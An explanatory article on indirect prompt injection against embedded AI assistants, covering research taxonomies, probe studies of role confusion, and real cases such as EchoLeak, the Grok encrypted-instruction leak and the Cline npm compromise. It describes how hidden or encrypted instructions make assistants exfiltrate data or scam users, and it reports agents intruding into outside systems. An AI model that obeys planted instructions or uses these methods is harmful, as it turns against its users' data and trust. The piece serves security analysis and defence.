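# Is a security or privacy disaster from embedded AI assistants inevitable, and is there really no known fix?

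## What did the 2023 warning claim, and what is an embedded assistant?

An embedded AI assistant is a language model built into a product such as a browser, a mailbox or an office suite, where it reads the user's own data and any web pages, messages and files the user asks it to read. In early 2023, security researchers began to warn that strangers could steer such assistants by planting text in that material. MIT Technology Review brought the warning to a general readership on 3 April 2023 in *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster*. The magazine reported that technology companies were racing to embed language models in their products, although the models were very easy to misuse and there was "no known fix".

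One of the three dangers the warning named was jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that the model produces what its developer trained it to refuse. People had already gotten ChatGPT to endorse conspiracy theories and suggest that users shoplift or build explosives. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was adding jailbreak prompts to its training data and using other chatbots to look for new ones, but another jailbreak appeared after every fix.

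The magazine considered indirect prompt injection a far bigger danger. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. It is indirect when the attacker puts the text in something the assistant will read for its user, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI had announced in late March that other companies could connect ChatGPT to products that browse and act on the internet. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich, expected this to be "pretty much a disaster from a security and privacy perspective". Arvind Narayanan of Princeton had tested the technique by adding a line of white text to his online biography, which bots could read but people could not see, asking Microsoft's Bing to mention a cow. A biography that Bing later generated listed his awards, "but unfortunately none for his work with cows". His Princeton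 page later carried the same request, addressed to chatbots in general. Kai Greshake, a security researcher and student in Germany, showed that visiting a web page could be enough to expose a user to an attack. When he opened a page he had made in Microsoft's Edge browser, hidden text on it made the built-in Bing chatbot pose as a Microsoft employee selling discounted products and try to get the user's credit card details.

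The remaining danger was data poisoning, which means planting material in a model's training data to change how the model later behaves. Tramèr and colleagues had shown that outsiders could do this cheaply. They had found no sign of real attacks, though Tramèr thought these were only a matter of time.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer who had studied prompt injection, told the magazine that no good remedies existed yet. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's work on AI security, said there was "no silver bullet at this point". Google and OpenAI declined to comment on how they were addressing the vulnerabilities. Narayanan was surprised that companies were dealing with vulnerabilities one at a time as they appeared, and wanted much more research done before problems arose.

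### How an assistant handles a request

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing what is likely to come next from all the text it has been given so far. The model can only produce text, so everything else an assistant does is carried out by ordinary software around it. When the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format to do something such as open a page, search a mailbox or send a message, the software carries it out. An assistant that acts in this way, by sending mail, buying goods or running code, is called an agent. The line between agents and other assistants is loose in practice, since the same product may summarise a message and then answer it.

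Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, used a prototype by Justin Alvey to show where the trouble starts. Alvey's assistant ran on a phone, took spoken requests, and could search and answer his mail. Suppose its user says "summarise my unread mail":

1. The software assembles the model's input. It begins with the developer's standing instructions, which describe the available tools and give examples of how to call them, and it ends with the user's request.
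2. The model produces a tool call that asks for the unread messages.
3. The software fetches the messages from the mail server and copies them, in the senders' own words, into the model's input.
4. From the whole of that input the model produces either a summary or a further tool call.
5. The software shows the user the summary, or carries out the further call and goes back to step 3.

The stranger's text enters the model's input at step 3 and stays there alongside the developer's instructions and the user's request. Models can't reliably treat it differently from either. Willison imagined an incoming email worded to produce a call at step 4 that would forward the three most interesting recent messages to an outsider and then delete the evidence. He argued that nothing in the default design would stop this.

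This was a thought experiment about someone else's prototype, but Willison did test how data could get out. He had written a plug-in that let ChatGPT query a database, and he typed the request himself, with no stranger's email involved. ChatGPT fetched user records and built a web link with the records in its address. Anyone who clicked such a link would send the data to whoever ran the site. Moving private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration, and it can happen without a tool for sending email.

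The same attack works through web search, with the instructions hidden in a web page instead of a message. Mark Riedl, an academic, put a hidden line on his profile page, and Bing began to describe him as a time travel expert. Email is still the standard example, though. In October 2026, Adrien Merveille of the security firm Check Point explained the attack in Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* using Microsoft 365 Copilot, which reads, summarises and sorts its users' email.

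The harm a successful injection can do depends on what the software does with the model's output. Willison's example of a harmless case was a translation program that a user tricks into talking like a pirate, since the output only goes back to that user. If the same model has access to a mailbox and a database and can send messages, he considers the same weakness "a genuinely dangerous vulnerability".

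### The first systematic account

Earlier work on prompt injection mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption, named indirect prompt injection and classified its consequences as security researchers classify other kinds of intrusion. They released a first version in February 2023, and Abdelnabi, Greshake and colleagues (2023) published the paper at a workshop in Copenhagen that November. Willison, in *Compromising LLMs*, called it the most thorough review of prompt injection attacks he had seen.

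The team built mock assistants on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, viewing and fetching web pages, reading and sending email, consulting an address book and storing notes. They prepared all the content these tools returned in advance, and the tools sent no requests to real systems. The team also tested Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. They sorted the possible harms into six groups and demonstrated attacks in each.

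| Harm | What the demonstrations achieved | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The assistant drew out the user's real name and offered a link that would carry it to the attacker | Mock-up, Bing Chat |
| Fraud | The chatbot announced a free gift card and told the user to verify an account to claim it | Bing Chat |
| Malware | The chatbot slipped malicious links into its answers; a mail assistant sent the planted text on to the user's contacts | Bing Chat; mock-up |
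| Intrusion | The assistant fetched fresh orders from the attacker, or picked the planted text up again from its stored notes; planted comments altered code suggestions | Mock-up; GitHub Copilot |
| Manipulated content | The chatbot gave false summaries, suppressed a chosen newspaper and denied that Einstein won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
| Availability | The chatbot stalled, or ran searches on corrupted queries | Bing Chat |

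The Bing results matter most because Bing Chat was a working product. According to Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, the first version of the paper relied on mock-ups, and the team got access to Bing Chat only after releasing that version. An optional feature let the chatbot read the page the user had open, so hidden text on that page was enough to manipulate it. In one test, the chatbot claimed to be placing an order for the user and asked for card details. Microsoft replied that it was taking action and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. On 1 March, Willison (2023) wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* that letting chatbots consume arbitrary text from untrusted sources was "a huge recipe for trouble".

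Two observations from these tests have stayed relevant longer than the particular attacks. First, Bing Chat would end a session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but it accepted the same sort of prompt from a web page, presumably because nobody had thought to filter that route. Second, the attacker hardly needed to plan. In one session, the planted text told the chatbot to persuade the user without arousing suspicion, but didn't say how. When a researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather, the chatbot moved on to his work, asked whether he wrote under his real name, and later offered him a link to an exclusive online community with a code made from that name.

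The evidence still has gaps. Greshake and colleagues gave no attack success rates because they judged long, shifting conversations too hard to score. They reported only that their planted texts often worked at the first attempt. To avoid harming anyone, they tested the browser's sidebar with local files rather than public pages. The attack on GitHub Copilot was much less effective inside larger programs. The researchers had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plug-ins, so they ran the self-spreading email, the demonstration closest to mass harm, only on their own mock-up.

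They reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft and were pessimistic about defences. One possible defence is a filter that removes instructions from incoming text before the assistant sees it. If the filter is itself a capable language model, the planted text may take control of it too, while a simpler program may miss instructions that the attacker has disguised or encoded. The team found it "hard to imagine a foolproof solution", but acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the candidate defences properly.

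### Four claims and a scale of severity

The question of whether disaster is inevitable folds together four claims, which call for different evidence:

1. The flaw is inherent: it lies in how language models work, so that careful programming of the product around the model would not remove it.
2. No fix is known.
3. Large-scale harm will follow.
4. Nobody can avoid that harm.

MIT Technology Review explicitly described the weakness as inherent, because the ability to follow instructions makes the models both useful and open to misuse. In more technical terms, Greshake and colleagues said that the models do not keep data and instructions apart. A July 2026 research paper, quoted in Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*, goes further and argues that full security is impossible.

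"No known fix" described the situation in April 2023, and both Willison and Siva Kumar limited the claim to that time. By a fix, Willison meant a defence that works every time, and he granted that plenty work 95 per cent of the time. Such a defence might be enough against accidents, but an attacker can search for the 5 per cent of cases where it fails and publish them. OpenAI was more optimistic. In documentation from early March, which Vice quoted, it hoped that marking the source of each piece of text would "eventually solve injections".

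That has not happened. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a foundation that works on software security, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. OpenAI now describes firm guarantees as "challenging" and expects the work to take years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. Still, there has been some improvement. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, relayed the result of a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts by email failed to get a secret out of one assistant. The challenge tested only that assistant with one set of instructions, so the result is no guarantee, but it would have been surprising in 2023.

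The magazine wrote that "experts" were warning of a disaster, but the only expert it quoted using the word was Tramèr, who prefaced it with "I think" and gave no date or number of victims. Checking the forecast requires a definition of "disaster". A reasonable one is an incident, or several with the same cause, that harms a very large number of people or organisations.

Nobody in the article said that a disaster was unavoidable. The nearest phrase is Tramèr's "only a matter of time", which referred to data-poisoning attacks. He thought chatbots in search engines gave attackers a strong financial motive for these. Several of the people who gave the warning clearly believed that companies had choices. Narayanan wanted them to do the research in advance. Greshake expected Microsoft to make Bing less useful until research caught up, which would be one way to avoid harm. Willison suggested that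 an assistant should show its user each email before sending it, though he admitted that this would stop only the cruder attacks. A reader therefore has to infer inevitability from the other claims, and to do so must also make assumptions about what assistants will have access to and how hard attackers will try.

The evidence ranges from staged tests to reports of actual losses, and the two are easy to confuse. The scale below sorts the evidence by what happened. It is a working scale and does not come from a standards body or published source.

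1. Laboratory demonstration: researchers make an attack work on a mock-up or in a controlled test.
2. Vulnerability in a live product: someone shows that an attack works on a product in actual use, with no known victims.
3. Incident with victims: people or organisations lose data, money or control of their systems, whether through an attacker or because the product leaked by itself.
4. Large-scale failure: as defined above.

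"Very large" has no exact threshold, so borderline cases will need argument. The number of users does not move a case up the scale, so a vulnerability in an assistant with a hundred million users stays at level 2 until it harms someone. By this measure, the self-spreading email of 2023 was a laboratory demonstration, while Narayanan's cow and Greshake's card scam were vulnerabilities in a live product. Greshake's scam ran in a preview version, on a page he had made himself. In April 2023 the magazine could not point to any victim of an indirect injection.

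## Why do language models confuse instructions with data?

A stranger's email or web page reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as the developer's instructions and the user's request. Labels in the sequence record where each piece came from. Models learn to use these labels, but nothing guarantees that they will.

### One sequence with labels in it

OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run, gives an example of such a sequence for a question about the weather in San Francisco. The sequence opens with a system message, which gives the model's name, the date and how much reasoning to do. The next part is a developer message, which contains an instruction to use a friendly tone and a list of functions the model can call, including one that looks up the weather. After the user's question, the model adds a short note that it needs the weather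 function, then a tool call that names the city. The surrounding software runs the lookup and adds the result, which is sunny and 20 degrees. It then sends the whole sequence back to the model, including the model's own note, and the model continues from the end with an answer.

The labels in this sequence are role tags. Special tokens mark the start and end of each message, and a word after the opening token names the source. For cases where instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks the sources from most to least authority: system, developer, user, the model's own output, and tool output. So if the weather service's reply contained a request to do something else, the model should stick to the user's question.

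An attacker can't easily forge the tags themselves. The provider's software adds them, according to *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026). If a user types the characters of a tag into a chat window, the software can break them up into ordinary tokens, so the model never receives the real marker. A stranger's web page normally arrives correctly labeled as tool output.

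A language model can confuse instructions with data even when the text is correctly labeled. The model turns every token into a list of numbers, and a series of layers updates each list using the tokens before it. A tag affects the numbers for the tokens that follow it, but so does every other token before them. Training teaches the model to follow user text and to treat tool text as information, but this is a learned tendency, and no separate mechanism checks that the model follows it.

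Role tags grew out of a way to format prompts and were not designed as a security system. Around 2020, a model given the question "What is 1 + 1?" might have replied "What is 2 + 2?" because it only continued the text. People got answers by laying out their prompts like a script, with a speaker's name before each line. In 2022, ChatGPT turned those names into tags that software inserted and users could no longer edit. Developers later added a tag for the results of simple function calls, and agents now receive everything from the outside world through that tag.

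### Why the database remedy doesn't carry over

Security engineers have dealt with a similar confusion before. The best-known case is SQL injection, named after the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up a customer's phone number by surname. A careless program pastes whatever the visitor typed straight into the command:

`SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

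The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. A customer called O'Brien breaks this, because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing mark and tries to read "Brien" as part of the command. Here the only result is an error, but an attacker can choose what comes after the apostrophe, and may be able to extract or change everything in the database.

The remedy is a parameterised query, which works like this:

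1. The program sends the command with a placeholder instead of a name: `SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`
2. The database parses the command and settles what it will do, which here is to search one column.
3. The program sends the name separately.
4. The database compares the name with the surnames it holds.

By step 4 the database has finished interpreting commands. If a visitor enters a complete SQL command as a surname, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds nobody. This protection works for any input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

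In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned security professionals not to expect an equivalent for language models. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so. On the surface this resembles SQL injection, because the system has treated data as an instruction.

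Developers do write prompts with a placeholder for the CV, but the software fills it in before the model receives anything, so the CV arrives as more tokens in the same sequence. The model has no equivalent of step 2, where the database works out what the command means before it receives the name. The computation that interprets the recruiter's request must also interpret the CV, because a model can't score a CV without taking in what it says. As David C puts it, inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". He contrasts this with a feature of ARM processors that tags areas of memory by purpose and enforces the separation. A role tag influences the model's output but doesn't enforce a separation.

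David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy instead, an older term for a program with wide permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. For example, an employee might ask a print service that can open every file in the company to print one he isn't allowed to read. If the service checks only its own permissions, it prints the file. Programmers can fix this by making the service check the employee's permissions, but the service has to know who made the request. A model can't reliably tell whether a request in its input came from its user or from a stranger's web page. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call, and says a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

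He thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, which is more cautious than some later versions of his conclusion. The caution is justified, because a model with no built-in distinction between instructions and data might still learn a reliable one. Models have no built-in distinction between French and English either, and they rarely confuse the two. Instructions and data are harder to separate because an attacker can keep rewording a message until the model gets it wrong. The claim that a fix is strictly impossible still needs a further, formal argument.

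Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attack peaked only around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few of those sites had protected themselves. According to David C, it took a decade of break-ins and data leaks to produce better defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications. Those companies would not have a remedy as complete as the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection.

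### How models judge where text comes from

The NCSC's argument covers what a model's design enforces, but not how well models learn to use the tags in practice. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell set out to measure this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), which they presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

They first distinguish two reasons a model might resist a planted command. It might recognize that the command is in tool output and so has no authority, in which case the wording shouldn't matter. Or the command might resemble attacks from the model's training, in which case a new wording could succeed. The model doesn't obey in either case, so the team examines the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token, to tell the two apart.

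To read them, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one property of a token from its hidden state. They took 250 passages of web text unrelated to chat and put each one inside five different tags, for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool, which gave 1,250 sequences for each model. Because the words were identical in all five versions, a probe could learn only what the tag did to the hidden states. In ordinary conversations, text with a user tag also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them might learn to recognise the style instead of the tag. For any token, a trained probe gives the probability of each role. The team calls the probability of the user role "userness" and names the others similarly.

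The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two gpt-oss models tested. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning scored 85 per cent on average for the reasoning role, while the user's messages and the model's answers scored 3 and 5 per cent. The researchers then removed every tag. Probes that had learned only the effect of tags should have detected no reasoning, but the reasoning still scored 83 per cent. When the researchers put the entire conversation inside user tags, the reasoning again scored 85 per cent for the reasoning role and only 2 per cent for the user role.

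Text that reads like reasoning produces much the same signal inside a language model as a reasoning tag does, and when the style and the tag disagree, the model goes by the style. Ye and colleagues compare this to judging a stranger's profession from dress and speech without checking ID, which works as long as nobody is trying to deceive.

They repeated the test on four models, this time putting user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags, as happens when a web page contains text that sounds like a user's command. If the models relied on the tags, userness should have fallen to around zero and "toolness" risen to nearly 100 per cent.

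| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags had some effect, most clearly in the last two models, but never outweighed the style of the text. The position of text can also mislead a model. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text near the start of the input scored close to 100 per cent for the system role, while a real system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5 per cent.

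To test whether these scores predict what models do, the researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a file of credentials to an outside server. They kept the command the same but prepared 212 variants of the text around it, changing the formatting and the claimed source of the command. They ran 1,000 attempts and grouped them by how much userness the probes measured in the command. The agent sent the file in 2 per cent of attempts in the lowest group and 70 per cent in the highest. Variants that attributed the command to the user made up about a quarter of the total but all of the top 5 per cent by userness. Userness still predicted whether the attack succeeded after the researchers controlled for the source each variant claimed.

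This is a correlation, and whatever made a variant sound like a user might also have made it more effective in some other way. A second experiment comes closer to showing a cause. The team had devised an attack in which planted text imitates the model's own earlier reasoning, which a model normally acts on without rechecking. Across six OpenAI models, the attack succeeded in an average of 61 per cent of attempts on a benchmark of harmful requests. When the team had another language model reword the planted text, keeping the argument but changing the style, success fell to 10 per cent. In gpt-oss-20b, the planted text's average score for the reasoning role fell from 79 to 29 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the model's genuine reasoning. The rewording may have changed more than style, but the argument alone clearly doesn't explain the attack's original success rate.

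The same confusion can arise without an attacker. Ye and colleagues mention a known fault in Anthropic's Claude models, which sometimes write text that sounds like a user's command and later treat it as a real one. This is serious in an agent, because users give permission for important actions through their messages.

### What the probes leave open

The probes covered four open models, whose hidden states outsiders can inspect, with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The experiment with 212 variants used only the smallest of the OpenAI models. The probes were also linear, so they can detect a role only along a single direction in the hidden states. A model might record the tags more accurately in a form that such probes would miss.

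The attack results are also dated. Ye and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the leading closed models could mostly resist the forged-reasoning attack. The researchers thought these models had learned to discount reasoning written in a style unlike their own, which would mean they still relied on style. That seems plausible, but the team had no probe results from those models to confirm it. If the explanation is right, the defence has a drawback, since a model that discounts its own reasoning benefits less from it.

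In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026), Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI adapted the probes to two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They compared five ways of detecting an injection from a model's internal state, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts for each model. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's response visibly did what the attacker wanted. The scores below are AUROC values, the probability that a randomly chosen attack ranks above a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

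| Signal | Successful attacks (Qwen / Gemma) | Failed attacks (Qwen / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted role probes | 0.822 / 0.802 | 0.631 / 0.757 |
| Attention moving from the user's task to the outside text | 0.949 / 0.887 | 0.691 / 0.636 |
| Probe trained to detect that an injection is present | 0.637 / 0.821 | 0.898 / 0.980 |

The role probes detected successful attacks better than failed ones, as expected if role confusion helps attacks succeed. This support is only indirect, because Gupta and Tembey measured how closely planted text resembled system messages, not user messages, and placed it in a user's message instead of a tool's output. They call their version exploratory, tested only one prompt format, and deliberately strengthened some of the attacks. The attention measure, which tracks how much the model draws on the outside text as it prepares to answer, separated successful attacks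 from harmless text better than the role probes did on both models. Role confusion may therefore be only part of what makes an attack work.

The last row of the table shows that the probe that detects injections did best on attacks that failed, perhaps because the crudest attacks are the easiest both to detect and to resist. But detection doesn't guarantee resistance. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues, which examined 634 steps where an agent had met an injection and a probe had flagged it. In 47 per cent of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took no defensive action.

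Other recent work also finds that models carry more information about instructions and data than they act on. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) trained probes to tell instructions from data, then tested them on text with formatting cues such as quotation marks reversed. The probes still scored about 0.92, while a classifier that used only the form of the text scored 0.51. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports that the early layers of a small model, Qwen3-4B, show whether an attack is present, but intervening before layer 19 almost never changed whether the model complied.

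A model can also be wrong about where its input came from. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), researchers injected text into tool outputs and compared role probes with asking the model where a passage had come from. The probes flagged every injection in 1,000 conversations with each of two models. Asking the model worked equally well until the researchers added a prefix. It then exposed none of the injections in Gemma 4 and a quarter of them in Qwen3.5.

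The hidden states of at least some models distinguish instructions from data, and a detector can read that distinction, but the models don't follow it consistently when they produce output. The statement that a model makes no distinction between the two is therefore too strong if taken literally.

### How the telephone network solved a similar problem

When the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote about the role-confusion study in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, a reader commented that role tags looked like in-band signalling, the engineering term for control signals that travel on the same channel as the content. Schneier had made the same comparison two years earlier in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*. In the 1960s, he recalled, anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls. The phone hacker John Draper noticed that a plastic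 whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. Others imitated the tones that signalled coins dropping into the phone, or the tones of the repair equipment.

AT&T could change the tones, make them more complicated or try to keep them secret. Each measure stopped particular tricks, but none could stop the whole class of attack, because commands to the telephone switch travelled along the same path as callers' voices. Signaling System 7, a new design that became a standard in the 1980s, solved this by moving the commands to a separate channel, so the switch no longer responded to callers whistling into the phone.

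Schneier argues that nobody can split a language model in the same way, because the data is meant to change how the model behaves. A telephone network could carry a conversation without understanding it, but an assistant has to interpret an email to summarise it. Sometimes the user even wants the assistant to follow instructions in an email, for instance when they ask it to do whatever a colleague's message requests. A separate channel for commands would have to allow for that without letting every other sender give the assistant instructions.

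In 2024 he expected defences to remain piecemeal, like AT&T's changes to its tones, and he doubted that anyone could fully trust an email assistant that outsiders can trick. But he thought a researcher would someday work out how to separate the two paths. Several groups have since tried to do so by changing how models represent data internally.

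## Have attacks on assistants caused real harm?

Attacks on assistants have caused some real harm, but the confirmed damage so far is small. In February 2026 an outsider published a tampered version of Cline, an AI coding tool, probably after taking over a bot that the company used to sort bug reports. The tampered version, which installed an unwanted program, was downloaded about 4,000 times. Most other public cases are vulnerabilities that researchers found in live products, with no known victims. Criminals have also started planting instructions in web pages and emails and selling tools for doing so, but there is little evidence yet that these attempts succeed.

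### Hijacked assistants and other AI incidents

The 2023 warning about prompt injection was about hijacking, in which an outsider gets an assistant to work against its own user or owner. In much of the AI-related crime reported in 2026, the agent was instead working for its own user, a criminal who used it to break into a victim's systems. The victim might not use AI at all.

On 14 September 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, announced the country's first personal data breach by an AI agent. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agent scanned some generic files, which enabled it to log in. It then searched the application for vulnerabilities and used them to change personal data and open invoices. The agency's president, Francisco Pérez Bes, said the agent served "as an instrument" for linking the phases of the attack. His wording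 suggests that an attacker used AI, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone turned an assistant against its user. The agency still had to investigate and had not said how many victims there were.

Simon Phillips of the security company CybaVerse thought the case implied that the attacker had bypassed an advanced model's safeguards. If he is right, the case is an example of jailbreaking, which the 2023 warning also covered, but it is not evidence that a stranger's email can take over an assistant.

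Other break-ins from the same months belong in the same class. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an amateur who used AI to do what once took more skill. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reported that India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, had identified a campaign in which attackers used publicly available AI hacking tools against Indian organisations for money. These victims lost data or control, but counting these attacks as hijackings would make prompt injection look far more damaging than the evidence shows.

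Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that agents from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic also got into outside systems during research or tests, without any planted instruction. It reports that OpenAI alone notified more than 100 organisations that may have been affected by its models.

### Vulnerabilities in live products

The main hijackings of deployed assistants since 2025 are listed below with their severity levels. Level 2 is a vulnerability in a live product, and level 3 is an incident with victims.

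| Made public | Product | What the attack reached | Known victims | Known use by anyone but researchers | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Internal company data | None | None | 2 |
| July 2026 | Claude for Chrome | Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar | None reported | None reported | 2 |
| August 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | A password in the user's inbox | None reported | None reported | 2 |
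| August 2026 | Grok | The user's chats and other personal information | None reported | None reported | 2 |
| February 2026 | Cline | The right to publish new versions, and through it users' machines | About 4,000 downloads | Yes, by an unidentified outsider | 3 |

Greshake and his colleagues had tested their email attacks only on a mock-up, but in 2025 the security company Aim Security showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. In the attack, which it called EchoLeak, an outsider sent an employee an email with planted instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and could send some of that material to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

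That repair dealt with one route into Copilot. In August 2026 researchers described an attack on the enterprise version in which a secret input made the assistant send out a password from the user's inbox. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) mentions that attack and reports another from the same week, against Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI.

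Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa developed the Grok attack. A user only had to ask Grok to summarise a web page that Utevsky had prepared. The page contained encrypted instructions, which Grok decrypted and followed, sending the user's data to an address the attacker controlled. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) explains that the usual filters scan text as it arrives, so they don't recognise an instruction that becomes readable only after decryption. xAI had known about the vulnerability since June, but the attack still worked when Ars Technica published its report on 20 August, so anyone else who found the method in that period could have used it on Grok's users.

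A month earlier, four research teams had published attacks on AI agents within about ten days, one of them involving poisoned memory. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) argues that all four had the same underlying flaw. The attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, fits that pattern only loosely. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but researchers at Manifold Security found that it didn't check whether a click was real. Any other extension installed in the browser could fake a click and make Claude read the user's mail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, because Claude would then read them silently.

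As in prompt injection, Claude acted with the user's permissions for somebody who didn't have them, which is the confused deputy problem again. But the mistake was in the ordinary software around the model, where a programmer can add a check on clicks. An attacker also had to get an extension onto the victim's computer first, whereas anyone can send a prompt injection by email. The case shows that a hijacked assistant can expose a lot of data, but it isn't evidence that the flaw in language models can't be fixed.

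These four demonstrations don't show how often criminals have tried similar attacks. The company that runs an assistant usually has the best records of such attempts, so outsiders must largely rely on it to say whether anyone exploited a flaw. For example, it was Microsoft that said EchoLeak affected no customers.

### The compromise of Cline

Cline makes a tool that helps programmers write code, and distributes one version through npm, a public registry from which developers install software packages. In *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company explained how an outsider published a version of the tool.

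On 21 December 2025, Cline added a bot running Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports submitted on GitHub, where Cline keeps its code. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the bot could run commands on the machine it ran on. An outsider could therefore make the bot run their code by putting instructions in a report's title.

On GitHub itself, the bot could read the project's code and write in bug reports, but it couldn't change the code. Cline had overlooked that the bot shared temporary storage with the automated process that released new versions each night. Someone who controlled the bot could tamper with that storage to get into the release process, which had the credentials for publishing new versions.

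The security researcher Adnan Khan found the problem and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the bot within half an hour and began replacing credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one continued to work. Cline believed it had finished because the management page it checked listed no active tokens.

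In the early hours of 17 February, Pacific time, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0. It was identical to the previous release except for an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. Cline published a corrected version and revoked the token about eight hours later. By then developers and their systems had downloaded the package roughly 4,000 times, according to StepSecurity figures quoted by The Hacker News (2026). Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so at least some of the downloads did install it.

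The number of people affected is less certain than the number of downloads. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, counts each download as a separate machine. The true number of machines is probably lower, because one developer may download a package several times and companies' automated systems also download packages.

There is also some doubt about how the intruder got the token. The grith.ai post says outright that it was through instructions in the title of a bug report. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have reached the credentials through the bot and says that a third party used the exposed token, but he doesn't identify that person or trace the theft step by step. He does credit Khan with finding signs of intrusion in the nightly release process. Prompt injection is therefore the likely route, and Cline itself presents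 the incident as an example of what can happen when an AI agent with broad access reads text from strangers.

The harm was mild. Rizwan says that nobody accessed users' data and that OpenClaw poses no security risk. The grith.ai post describes OpenClaw more critically, as an agent with full system access that nobody had agreed to install. Either way, the incident had victims, since the developers temporarily lost control over what was on their computers and Cline lost control of its releases. The intruder could have used the same token to distribute a program that stole passwords, and seems to have held back mainly by choice.

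The attack depended on several ordinary mistakes as well as the injection. The tampered version would not have appeared if Cline had acted on Khan's first report, kept the bot away from the release process's storage, or deleted the right token. Cline has since stopped using AI to sort bug reports and has replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific piece of source code. It says any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and won't be able to run commands.

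### Planted instructions on the public web

Cline's intruder had a particular target, but attackers can also leave instructions on a web page and wait for an assistant to read them. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for such pages in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion pages. Software first searched for phrases typical of known prompt injections. Google then used its Gemini model to assess whether the text was a natural part of the page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles and research papers about prompt injection are full of examples.

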